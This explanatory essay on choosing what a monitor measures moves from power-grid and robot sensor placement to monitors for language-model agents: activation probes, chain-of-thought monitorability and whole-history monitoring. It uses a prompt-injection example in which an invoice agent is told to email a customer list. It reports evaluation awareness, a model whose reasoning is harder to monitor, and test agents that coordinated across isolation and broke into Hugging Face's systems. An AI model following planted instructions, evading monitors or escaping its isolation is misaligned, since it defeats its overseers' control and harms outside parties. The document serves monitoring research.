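Electricity companies have a similar problem when they decide where to install phasor measurement units. Each unit is installed at a bus, a point in the grid where lines meet. It measures the voltage there, including its timing, and the current in each connected line. Engineers can then calculate the voltage at the other end of each line, so one unit covers its own bus and all the neighbouring ones.

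*A Unifying Framework for the Electrical Structure-Based Approach to PMU Placement* (2013) writes the problem as an integer program:

minimise Σ xᵢ subject to Nx ≥ 1, with each xᵢ either 0 or 1

Here xᵢ is 1 if bus i gets a unit, and row i of the matrix N has a 1 for bus i and each of its neighbours. The condition requires at least one unit on or next to every bus.

The IEEE 14-bus grid is a standard test case with 20 connections. Four units are enough to cover it, for example at buses 2, 6, 7 and 9. Three are too few, because no unit can cover more than one of buses 1, 8, 10 and 12.

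Greedy selection needs five units. It places the first at bus 4, where it covers six buses, more than it would anywhere else. But that unit covers none of buses 1, 8, 10 and 12, and each of these needs a separate unit, so the grid still needs four more.

*Optimal PMU Placement Using Nonlinear Programming* (2015) reports a method that finds several equally small placements on IEEE test grids and ranks them by redundancy. On the 14-bus grid, four units at buses 2, 8, 10 and 13 cover every bus exactly once. Four units at buses 2, 6, 7 and 9 also cover every bus, but they cover four of the buses more than once, which makes them the better choice if the installation costs are the same.

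Knowing more about the grid can replace a sensor. Units at buses 2, 6 and 9 cover every bus except bus 8, whose voltage can be calculated from the currents at bus 7. Bus 7 has no generator or customers, so the currents flowing into it add up to zero. The units give the voltages at buses 4, 7 and 9, which determine two of the three currents at bus 7. The zero sum gives the third current, which in turn gives the voltage at bus 8. For the larger IEEE 118-bus grid, *Application of Machine Learning for Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) uses such equations and arrives at 29 units.

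### Measurements that are useful only together

Greedy selection can fail completely when V doesn't have diminishing returns. Suppose a system's action depends on whether an even number of 100 independent fair bits are on. If you know 99 of the bits, the last is equally likely to make the total even or odd, so you know nothing about the action. V is therefore 0 for every set of up to 99 bits and 1 bit of information for the full set. No single bit raises V on its own, so a greedy program that stops when no addition raises V will return an empty set.

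If the property being monitored depends only on whether the total of 100 independent bits is even, the smallest sufficient set contains all 100 bits when the candidates are raw bits, but only one measurement when the candidates also include whether the total is even.

Adding more computed candidates won't necessarily find the right measurement. Each of the 2^100 subsets of bits has its own even-or-odd measurement, and only the one that uses all 100 bits reveals anything about the action. Even a measurement that uses 99 of them gives no sign that the search is close. The designer would have to identify the right measurement another way, for example by reading the program.

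Smaller combinations of measurements are easier to find. If a robot stops whenever two signals disagree, each signal alone may fail to predict the stop, even though the two together do. Testing all pairs of 100 candidates takes only 4,950 evaluations, so a designer can check pairs before concluding that a measurement is useless.

Ye and colleagues give an example in which greedy selection finds a useful sensor but the wrong one. The system has three variables. The first, x₁, changes slowly, while x₂ and x₃ take new random values at every step. The designer can install two of three sensors, which have no errors of their own but mix the variables:

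- Sensor 1 reads x₁ + hx₂ + hx₃.
- Sensor 2 reads x₁ + hx₃.
- Sensor 3 reads x₂ + x₃.

If h is large, sensor 2 is the best single sensor because its reading of x₁ contains the least noise. Greedy selection therefore picks it first, and neither of the other sensors can remove the noise that remains. But sensors 1 and 3 together give x₁ exactly, since subtracting h times sensor 3's reading from sensor 1's leaves x₁. If x₁ keeps 99% of its value from one step to the next, the greedy pair's total squared prediction error approaches about 17 times the best pair's as h grows.

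In earlier simulations cited by Ye and colleagues, greedy selection worked well on randomly generated systems, so such failures may be uncommon. But engineered systems aren't random. Engineers often install one sensor specifically to correct another, and greedy selection can undervalue both.

### Learning where to measure from data

Designers may have recordings of a system without having a good model of it. Manohar, Brunton and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction*, use recordings of the full state to choose a few locations:

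1. Find a small number r of patterns that can be combined to reproduce the recordings closely.
2. Put a sensor where the patterns are strongest overall.
3. At every other location, subtract the part that the first sensor already accounts for, then choose the strongest remaining location.
4. Repeat until there are r sensors.

The r readings give r equations for the strengths of the r patterns, and those strengths give an estimate of the full state. The selection steps are a standard matrix calculation called QR factorization with column pivoting.

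Suppose a battery's temperature varies in two patterns, with strengths of (3, 0) at one location, (2.9, 0.2) at a second and (0, 1) at a third. The method chooses the first location. Subtracting what that sensor accounts for leaves (0, 0.2) at the second and (0, 1) at the third, so the method chooses the third next. The second location initially ranked above the third, but a sensor there would mostly have repeated the first reading.

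In a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, Manohar and colleagues needed only 42 sensors to reconstruct the flow at about 90,000 grid points. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than with randomly placed sensors. They also reconstructed 1,024-pixel photographs of faces better from 50 chosen pixels than from 300 random ones, even though they used a method designed for random samples on the random pixels.

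These tests are favourable because the cylinder flow repeats regularly and the researchers trained the method on other photographs of the same people. The results may be worse for a new flow or a new face. The method also favours patterns that account for much of the variation. Manohar and colleagues found it hard to isolate intermittent events such as El Niño in 27 years of sea temperatures. A monitor that has to detect a rare failure could have the same problem.

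Researchers continue to develop these matrix methods. *Data-driven optimization of sparse sensor placement in thermal hydraulic experiments* (2025) uses column pivoting to place sensors in experiments on heat and fluid flow. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) chooses sensor locations by selecting columns from a matrix that describes how readings at different places vary together.

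But the chosen locations may be poor if a different kind of program does the reconstruction. *Flow Field Reconstruction with Sensor Placement Policy Learning* (2026) tested four placements with a neural network, putting sensors at 10% of the available locations. The errors are mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Placement | Error |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 3.09 |
| Random | 4.11 |
| D-optimal, a method from experimental design | 6.31 |
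| QR pivoting | 6.99 |

The comparison with random placement isn't quite fair, because the researchers drew new random locations for every frame but kept the two optimised sets fixed. Even so, QR pivoting had more than twice the error of even spacing. Designers should therefore score candidate sets with the program that will use the readings, even if this makes the search slower.

### Spare sensors

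If sensor B fails in the six-fault example, the best pair no longer detects faults 1, 2 and 5. Ballotta and colleagues explain that to tolerate any s failures, a designer has to cover each item s + 1 times.

To tolerate the failure of any one sensor, the set needs at least two sensors that detect each fault. Sensors A, B and C together already cover each of faults 1 to 4 twice, so adding a fourth sensor that detects faults 5 and 6 is enough. Sensor A, which the smallest set did not need, is now useful as a spare. On the 14-bus grid, the designer applies the same requirement by replacing the 1 on the right of the condition with a 2, which raises the minimum from four units to nine.

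This rule assumes that a failed sensor stops reporting. If it gives false readings instead, one spare isn't enough to tell which sensor is wrong, as with the car's camera and lidar. The spares also need to fail independently, since two sensors on the same power cable could fail together.

Designers can test a finished set by removing sensors from it. With 40 sensors, there are 40 ways to lose one, 780 ways to lose two, and about 850 million ways to lose ten. Ye and colleagues proved that, for a Kalman filter, no efficient algorithm can always find a combination of lost sensors whose effect is within a fixed factor of the worst possible. Tests of many failures at once may therefore miss the most damaging combination.

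### Sets that change during operation

A monitor can read different sensors at different times. Suppose the delivery robot's radio can send ten readings a second, one at a time. The rank test showed that no single sensor is sufficient for the whole state of the robot's body, but the robot can alternate between position and temperature. The battery heats up slowly, so one temperature reading every ten seconds might be enough, leaving 99 of every 100 slots for position. Each temperature reading lengthens the gap between position readings from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.3 metres instead of the usual 0.15.

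Finding the best schedule is harder than finding the best fixed set. With ten sensors and one reading at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 schedules. Ballotta and colleagues report that diminishing returns generally do not hold over several steps, even for an information measure that has them for a single step, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

For a Kalman filter, designers can shorten the search by comparing partial schedules of the same length. They can discard a schedule if it leaves at least as much uncertainty as another about every combination of variables, because adding the same later measurements to both will never make it the more accurate one. If too many schedules remain, designers can also discard those that are only slightly better than another, with a limited loss of accuracy.

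Designers can also prepare a few sets for the monitor to switch between. The robot might use one set on dry floors and another on wet floors, where its estimate of the floor's grip affects braking. Both sets need to include the measurement that detects a wet floor, so that the monitor can switch at the right time.

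## Choosing what to read in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a message or a *tool call*, which tells other software to do something, such as search a mailbox or make a payment. The software adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats. An operator can read any of the text in this loop, and an operator who runs the model can also read its activations.

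### What there is to read

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It opens a supplier's email, which contains a planted instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The operator has five kinds of measurement to choose from:

| Measurement | What it might show | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The planted instruction | Whether the agent will follow it |
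| Written reasoning | A plan to send the list | Any step the model didn't write down |
| Tool calls | The command that emails the list | Why the agent issued it |
| Outputs | A report that the invoice is paid | Anything the report doesn't mention |
| Activations | A pattern that precedes the command | What the pattern means |

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that a model produces to work through a task before it answers or acts.

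To block emails to unapproved addresses, the operator needs only the tool calls. To find out why the agent tried to send the list, the operator also needs the inputs. To predict the call before the model writes it, the operator needs the reasoning or the activations.

The operator can keep all the text but will probably have to reduce the activations to a single number on the chip.

### Training a probe

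A probe is the usual way to get that number. To build a simple one, a developer would:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for example as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the texts through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Average the activations over all the tokens in each text, which gives one list of numbers, z.
4. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score s = b + w·z high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones.
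5. Use other labelled texts to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

The model's own weights don't change. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into a probability of harm. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with average activations of (1.5, 0.5) would score −1 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5, which converts to 82%. A text with (0.5, 1) would score −1, which converts to 27%.

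Probing a layer with 8,192 activations takes 8,192 multiplications per token. With the usual design, the 80-layer network described earlier would have about 64 billion weights and use nearly all of them on every token. The probe would then account for about one part in eight million of the arithmetic.

Copying the activations out of the model also takes time, but Gao measured little slowdown in a model with 7 billion weights. Capturing one layer did not measurably change the speed of a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%. The captured activations occupied 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include running the probe or having a person review its alarms.

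A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, so it can't represent a rule such as "harmful if these two activations have opposite signs". Adding the product of the two activations would let it do so, because the product is negative exactly when the signs differ. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add such products to a linear probe in stages. Their monitor computes the linear score first, and computes the products only if that score is unclear. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts, it performed about as well as when it computed every term each time, while using only slightly more weights on average than the linear probe.

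### Layers, tokens and pooling

The developer also has to choose which layer to read. The first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, and the last layers mostly determine the next token, so a middle layer is a common choice, though not always a good one.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model was processing a test question or an ordinary conversation. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random test question above a random conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around 0.5. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens instead, probes on the middle layers could also separate the two kinds of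 prompt. Someone who had tried only the last token in a middle layer might have concluded that the information wasn't there. The best of 80 layers may also look good only by luck, so developers should choose the layer using different data from the final test.

Combining the scores of many tokens into one is called *pooling*. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and the probe scores those ten tokens 5 and the rest −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5, which would flag the prompt.

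Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long texts. A 900,000-token prompt contains 90,000 separate ten-token passages. If all are harmless and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 59%. An *attention probe* is a compromise in which training also determines each token's weight in the average.

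### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices on a realistic problem. The probes read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to distinguish from requests for legitimate security work, such as checking a program for weaknesses.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, but also tested them on much longer ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They compared the probes with language models instructed to classify the same prompts.

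Their overall score is a weighted error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and frequent false alarms would disrupt normal use.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
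| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack, as the averaging example suggests. The selected probe, which uses the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% of them. Another probe was trained with attention weights but then used the highest-scoring individual tokens. It missed none of the long attacks but raised a false alarm on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

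Training on long prompts would also have solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Better pooling gave nearly the same accuracy without the extra cost.

In a figure caption, the paper claims better performance than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The cost advantage is clear, but in the main results Flash and Pro performed slightly better than the selected probe. The uncertainties are wide enough that it seems fairest to call the three comparable. The weighted error also makes all these monitors look better at catching attacks than they are. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that the researchers had disguised, while Flash missed 14% and 21%.

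A monitor can also combine the probe with a language model, using the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and the language model's otherwise. Referring 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars again overlap. Referring more than the optimal share made the results worse, presumably because Flash overrode some of the probe's correct classifications.

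If checking a prompt with Flash costs one unit and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, a million prompts cost:

- 1,000,000 units with Flash alone;
- 100 units with the probe alone;
- 80,100 units with the probe and 8% referrals, if the referred prompts are of average length.

Referrals account for almost all of the combined monitor's cost, so a cheaper probe would save very little. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination can still outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Reaching that cost would require fewer or shorter referrals than in this calculation.

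They also automated part of the search for a good design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probes, one of which had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the selected probe. Unlike greedy selection from a fixed list, this search can produce new ways to combine measurements. But it can also favour probes that scored well by chance, and the researchers think that a large early improvement came partly from favourable random starting points. Google has used the study's findings in probes that monitor Gemini in public use.

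### Whether activations add anything to the text

If a monitor has the complete inputs, activations can only reduce the computation it needs, so their practical benefit depends on the text monitor they are compared with.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights. One text monitor was a smaller language model that the researchers trained on the same kind of data as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier. They tested each monitor on complete responses, and then on responses as the model generated them.

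| Monitor | AUROC on complete responses | Harmful responses caught during generation | Median point of detection | Safe responses that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

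The text monitors were better at judging complete responses, but during generation the rolling probe did better than the trained text monitor on every measure. Qwen3Guard usually flagged a response sooner than the rolling probe, after about 17 tokens of a 500-token response versus about 70, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms. The probes need much less computation because they use activations that already exist. An operator who reviews finished conversations might therefore choose a text monitor, while one who has to watch every response as it appears might prefer the rolling probe.

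In their 2026 study of activation monitors, Oldfield and colleagues also tested how much worse a monitor performs when it uses the model's activations from an altered version of the conversation. In one task, they asked models questions with two possible answers and gave them a hint, such as the user's opinion. The monitor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, a planted instruction told the model to accept a proposed change to a program.

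One monitor used the model's computations from the original conversation. Three others used computations from the same model after the researchers had changed the conversation in one of these ways:

- they paraphrased the input;
- they put the same text into a single message;
- they kept the conversation as it was but added an instruction at the start.

Across four models on the first task, the original computations gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The two controls that kept the exact wording gave 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrase gave 0.87 to 0.91. The original computations beat the strongest control in every case, but by at most 0.014, which means ranking about 14 more pairs correctly in every 1,000.

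The experiment suggests that a monitor loses very little when the same model rereads the exact text in a different format. It doesn't show that a separate text classifier would do as well, because all four monitors read activations.

The gap between the model's log-probabilities for its two possible answers, a single number from the original run, was also informative, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It was much less reliable on questions where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference, with its AUROC falling by as much as 0.275. On those questions, the monitor with the original computations had the highest average in all four models, often by a comparatively large margin, so these may be the cases where the full activations are most worth reading. But the researchers used questions with one-word answers and turned off the models' written reasoning, so the result may not apply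 to an agent on a long task.

Gao found that activations clearly helped in two other tasks. With thresholds set to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, adding activations to a word-based monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 38% to 64%. In the second task, predicting whether a model would refuse a request before the model had written anything, adding activations raised the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. The text monitor in the second task was stronger than in the first because it included forecasts from a larger language model.

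Activations didn't help predict whether an agent would follow a planted instruction, as in the invoice example. In Gao's data from before the final test, a monitor using only text had an AUROC of 0.90, and one combining text and activations had 0.89. In the final test, the text monitor caught two of 38 cases at the 5% budget, and the combined monitor caught one. Both results come from one layer of one 7-billion-weight model, so another layer or model might do better.

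Guan and colleagues tested a probe on a 14-billion-weight model after further training, harmless in itself, had weakened the model's safeguards. Half of the attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded. Blocking the responses that the probe flagged cut this to 4%, with a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. This is good evidence that the probe's alarms were useful, but blocking could also work with an accurate alarm that read only the text, so the result doesn't show that the activations contained information the text lacked.

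Activations can also show a distinction that a model's output rarely mentions. In all six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, a probe on the best layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions, another language model found no sign that the model had identified the test. The probe could be detecting style, which also differs between test questions and ordinary conversation, so these results don't establish that the models recognised the tests without mentioning it. The probe's score also barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

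### The J-space

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. A more general monitor would need a small part of the activations that carries information about many properties. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a candidate found in Anthropic's Claude models.

Their method looks for activations that affect what the model might write, now or later. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one token would change the final layer at that token and all later ones. They average this effect over many tokens and 1,000 texts:

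J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer. J is a table of numbers that converts a change in h into the average change in h_final. Multiplying h by J, and then by the table the model normally uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out words that an activation makes more likely in general, rather than only in one text.

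Each token in the vocabulary then has its own direction among the activations. The *J-space* is the set of activations formed by adding together a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. Although neither number was in the sentence, "nine" appeared among the top readings in the later layers, and "seven" appeared in layers after that. In another case, readings taken while a model processed suspicious search results identified them as a planted instruction. The operator of the invoice agent would want this kind of information.

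To test whether the J-space influences what the model writes, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representation of each item into its J-space part, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. When they replaced one item's J-space part with another's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest with changes of the same size. The 5% effect disappeared when they kept the new item from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

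Choosing measurements by how much they vary can therefore miss what affects the answer. The sensor-placement method that looks for the strongest patterns in recorded data would mostly have captured the other 90% of the variance, which had little effect on the answer. However, the comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the researchers defined it by its effect on words and then tested that same effect.

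The method is also insufficient for some questions. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Each direction stands for a single token, so the basic method can't represent a concept that takes several tokens. More importantly, Anthropic reports that the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still conversed normally but lost the ability to do more complex reasoning.

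The J-space can miss information that the model is using. For example, when the model was asked to continue a story set in the past, it used a past-tense verb, but the word "past" didn't appear in the readings until the researchers asked when the story took place. If an agent can take a harmful action as routinely as it uses the right tense, the J-space might not show it.

A monitor that checks the J-space for a few chosen words needs only one multiplication per activation for each word, whereas scoring the whole vocabulary takes far more arithmetic than a linear probe. The monitor needs no labelled examples of harm, but someone still has to choose the words and test whether they predict the actions that matter.

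### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to use than activations because people can read it directly. Its value depends on how much of the model's actual reasoning it contains.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of a model's chain of thought. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Suppose the invoice agent writes "the amount matches the order, so I will pay" and then emails the customer list as well. Its reasoning is legible but lacks coverage, because it doesn't mention the email.

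The researchers had a language model grade both properties, and several leading models of the time scored highly on difficult problems. They present this grading as a check on ordinary behaviour, to use alongside tests of models that are trying to avoid detection. A high score doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer, since a person might reach the same answer by a different route.

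Testers can check this more directly by making a change and observing its effect. According to Gao's summary, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* defines a measure of monitorability and three kinds of test, based on interventions, the model's process and properties of the outcome. Oldfield and colleagues adapted the intervention test for their experiment with hints. The testers run each question with and without the hint, so they know whether the hint changed the answer and can check whether a monitor reaches the same conclusion.

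Written reasoning may be informative in one model but not in the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring this reasoning a fragile opportunity and warns that people would have less to read if models reasoned in lists of numbers instead of words.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its earlier ones. The model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack, a technology news site. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The decrease means that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour, according to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

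OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm undetected. If one model misbehaves in 10 of every million tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, the monitor misses one. If another model misbehaves in only 4 but the monitor catches half, it misses two. OpenAI says that keeping written reasoning monitorable is still a core research goal.

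Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it so far that nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

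An operator who relies on written reasoning therefore has to test it again whenever the model changes. Tool calls are more dependable in this respect. If every action goes through a tool, the invoice agent can't send the customer list without issuing a call, even if it doesn't write down why.

### One message or the whole history

Developers who monitor an agent's tool calls still have to decide how much of the conversation to read with them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 text monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some transcripts contained planted instructions, and in others a user's harmful goal became clear only over several requests.

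Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99 for planted instructions and 0.95 for harmful goals. Monitors that judged the content sent to the agent scored only 0.52 on planted instructions, little better than guessing, because the harmless transcripts in that test contained the same kind of planted instructions, which the agent refused to follow. The two cases couldn't be separated from the inputs alone, as with two faults that have identical rows in a fault table.

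The simplest monitor in the study reads only the agent's current message, while others read everything up to that point. The difference in cost grows quickly with the length of the task. For a run of 70 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor would process:

| What the monitor reads | Number of readings | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Each message on its own | 70 | 14,000 |
| The whole history, once at the end | 1 | 14,000 |
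| The whole history, every ten messages | 7 | 56,000 |
| The whole history, at every message | 70 | 497,000 |

At $1 per million tokens, reading each message on its own would cost 1.4 cents per run, and rereading the history with each new message would cost about 50 cents. Doubling the number of messages would double the first cost and roughly quadruple the second. A monitor that stores its calculations from earlier messages could avoid much of the repetition, but it would need memory for every conversation in progress.

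Reading the transcript once at the end takes little compute but can't prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and sends stolen passwords to an outsider at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would be too late. For planted instructions, the median window between commitment and completion was two messages long, so a monitor that reads every tenth message would have about a one-in-five chance of checking in time. For harmful goals spread over several requests, the median window was ten messages, but all the monitors were still poor at raising their first alarm within it.

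More history doesn't always help a monitor. Arike and others found that monitors often do better when they see less. Hills and others studied harm that built up over several changes to a program. Showing a monitor more history didn't solve the problem, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs from one message to the next succeeded.

A probe is another way to use the history. The agent's model processes the whole conversation to write its next message, so its current activations already depend on all of it, and a probe can read them without processing the history again. The developer would have to test whether the activations contain a usable record of gradual harm. Gao's results with planted instructions are a reason not to assume they do.

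The operator could also save the full reading for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and hold each one until the monitor finishes. If the 70-message run has three such actions, at messages 20, 45 and 68, reading the whole history before each takes 26,600 tokens, about a nineteenth of the number needed to reread it at every message. Monitors that use less compute would still have to cover everything else the agent writes, and the operator would have to know in advance which actions are irreversible.

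## What a reduced set misses and how to find out

A monitor may run for months before anyone discovers that its measurements leave out something important. The simplest omission is a variable nobody reads, such as robot B's counter, or a combination nobody computes, such as whether the total of 100 bits is even. A set can also fail when it seems to include the right variable:

| How the set fails | Worked case |
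|---|---|
| The readings are too far apart | A 9 Hz vibration that looks like 1 Hz |
| One quantity stands in for another | The valve light at Three Mile Island |
| Each record covers one member of a group | The Hugging Face incident |
| The system changes after designers choose the set | A probe on an updated model |
| Training rewards a good reading | A penalty for writing about cheating |

### Readings taken too far apart

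Suppose one of the delivery robot's wheels has a flat spot that shakes the robot once per turn. The wheel's circumference is a sixth of a metre, so at 1.5 metres per second it turns nine times a second and produces a 9 Hz vibration. An accelerometer takes ten readings a second. Between readings the wheel makes 0.9 of a turn, which leaves it in the same position as 0.1 of a turn backwards. The readings therefore repeat once a second, exactly as they would for a 1 Hz vibration:

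cos(2π × 9 × n/10) = cos(2π × 1 × n/10)

for every reading n. Engineers call this *aliasing*. A technician who trusted the readings might look for something that sways once a second, such as a loose parcel. If the robot sped up slightly, so that the wheel turned ten times a second, every reading would be the same and the vibration would disappear from the data.

No later analysis of these readings can separate the two vibrations. The sampling rate has to be more than twice the highest frequency present, so here the accelerometer would need more than 18 readings a second. If the radio can't carry that many, engineers can filter out fast vibrations before sampling, which removes the false 1 Hz signal but also hides the flat spot. A small program beside the sensor might work better, sampling quickly and transmitting only the strength of the fast vibration.

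The technician can also check by recording again at 11 readings a second. A real 1 Hz vibration would still look like 1 Hz, but the 9 Hz one would now look like 2 Hz.

### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, traces the accident to a failed feedwater pump. After the pump failed, the reactor's pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

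The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for over two hours. The light had been installed because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. Like the delivery robot's brake command, it did not depend on whether the equipment worked.

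Relying on a second stand-in, the water level in the pressurizer, did more damage. The operators were used to keeping the water in this tank, which controls the system's pressure, at a set level. They worried that the whole system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that the full supply would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

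The plant had measurements that could have revealed the leak. At another plant in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the pressurizer's level rose while the pressure fell. An engineer analysed this combination more than a year before the accident and sent his work to the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator. Neither passed a warning to the companies running the plants.

The light was one of several problems. The Commission also criticised the operators' training and procedures. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also says other instruments gave inadequate or misleading information. A sensor on the valve would have removed one error, but the operators would still have had to notice its reading among the alarms.

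### Messages between isolated agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

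A single agent's transcript could show that it had found the board, but not how many agents were involved. Agents averaged about 58 messages and files each, so a rule that flagged any agent with more than 100 would have missed an average participant, though it would have caught the busiest coordinator, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. Counting how many different agents wrote to the same place would have measured the problem much more directly.

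Pooled records also help explain why the agents were there. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A single transcript shows only that one agent failed, so it takes results from many agents to suggest that a task may be impossible.

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack. The dates in this table come from its own account:

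| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and took it offline |
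| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board on the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

Individual employees and tools had detected parts of the problem weeks earlier. When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or how much it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

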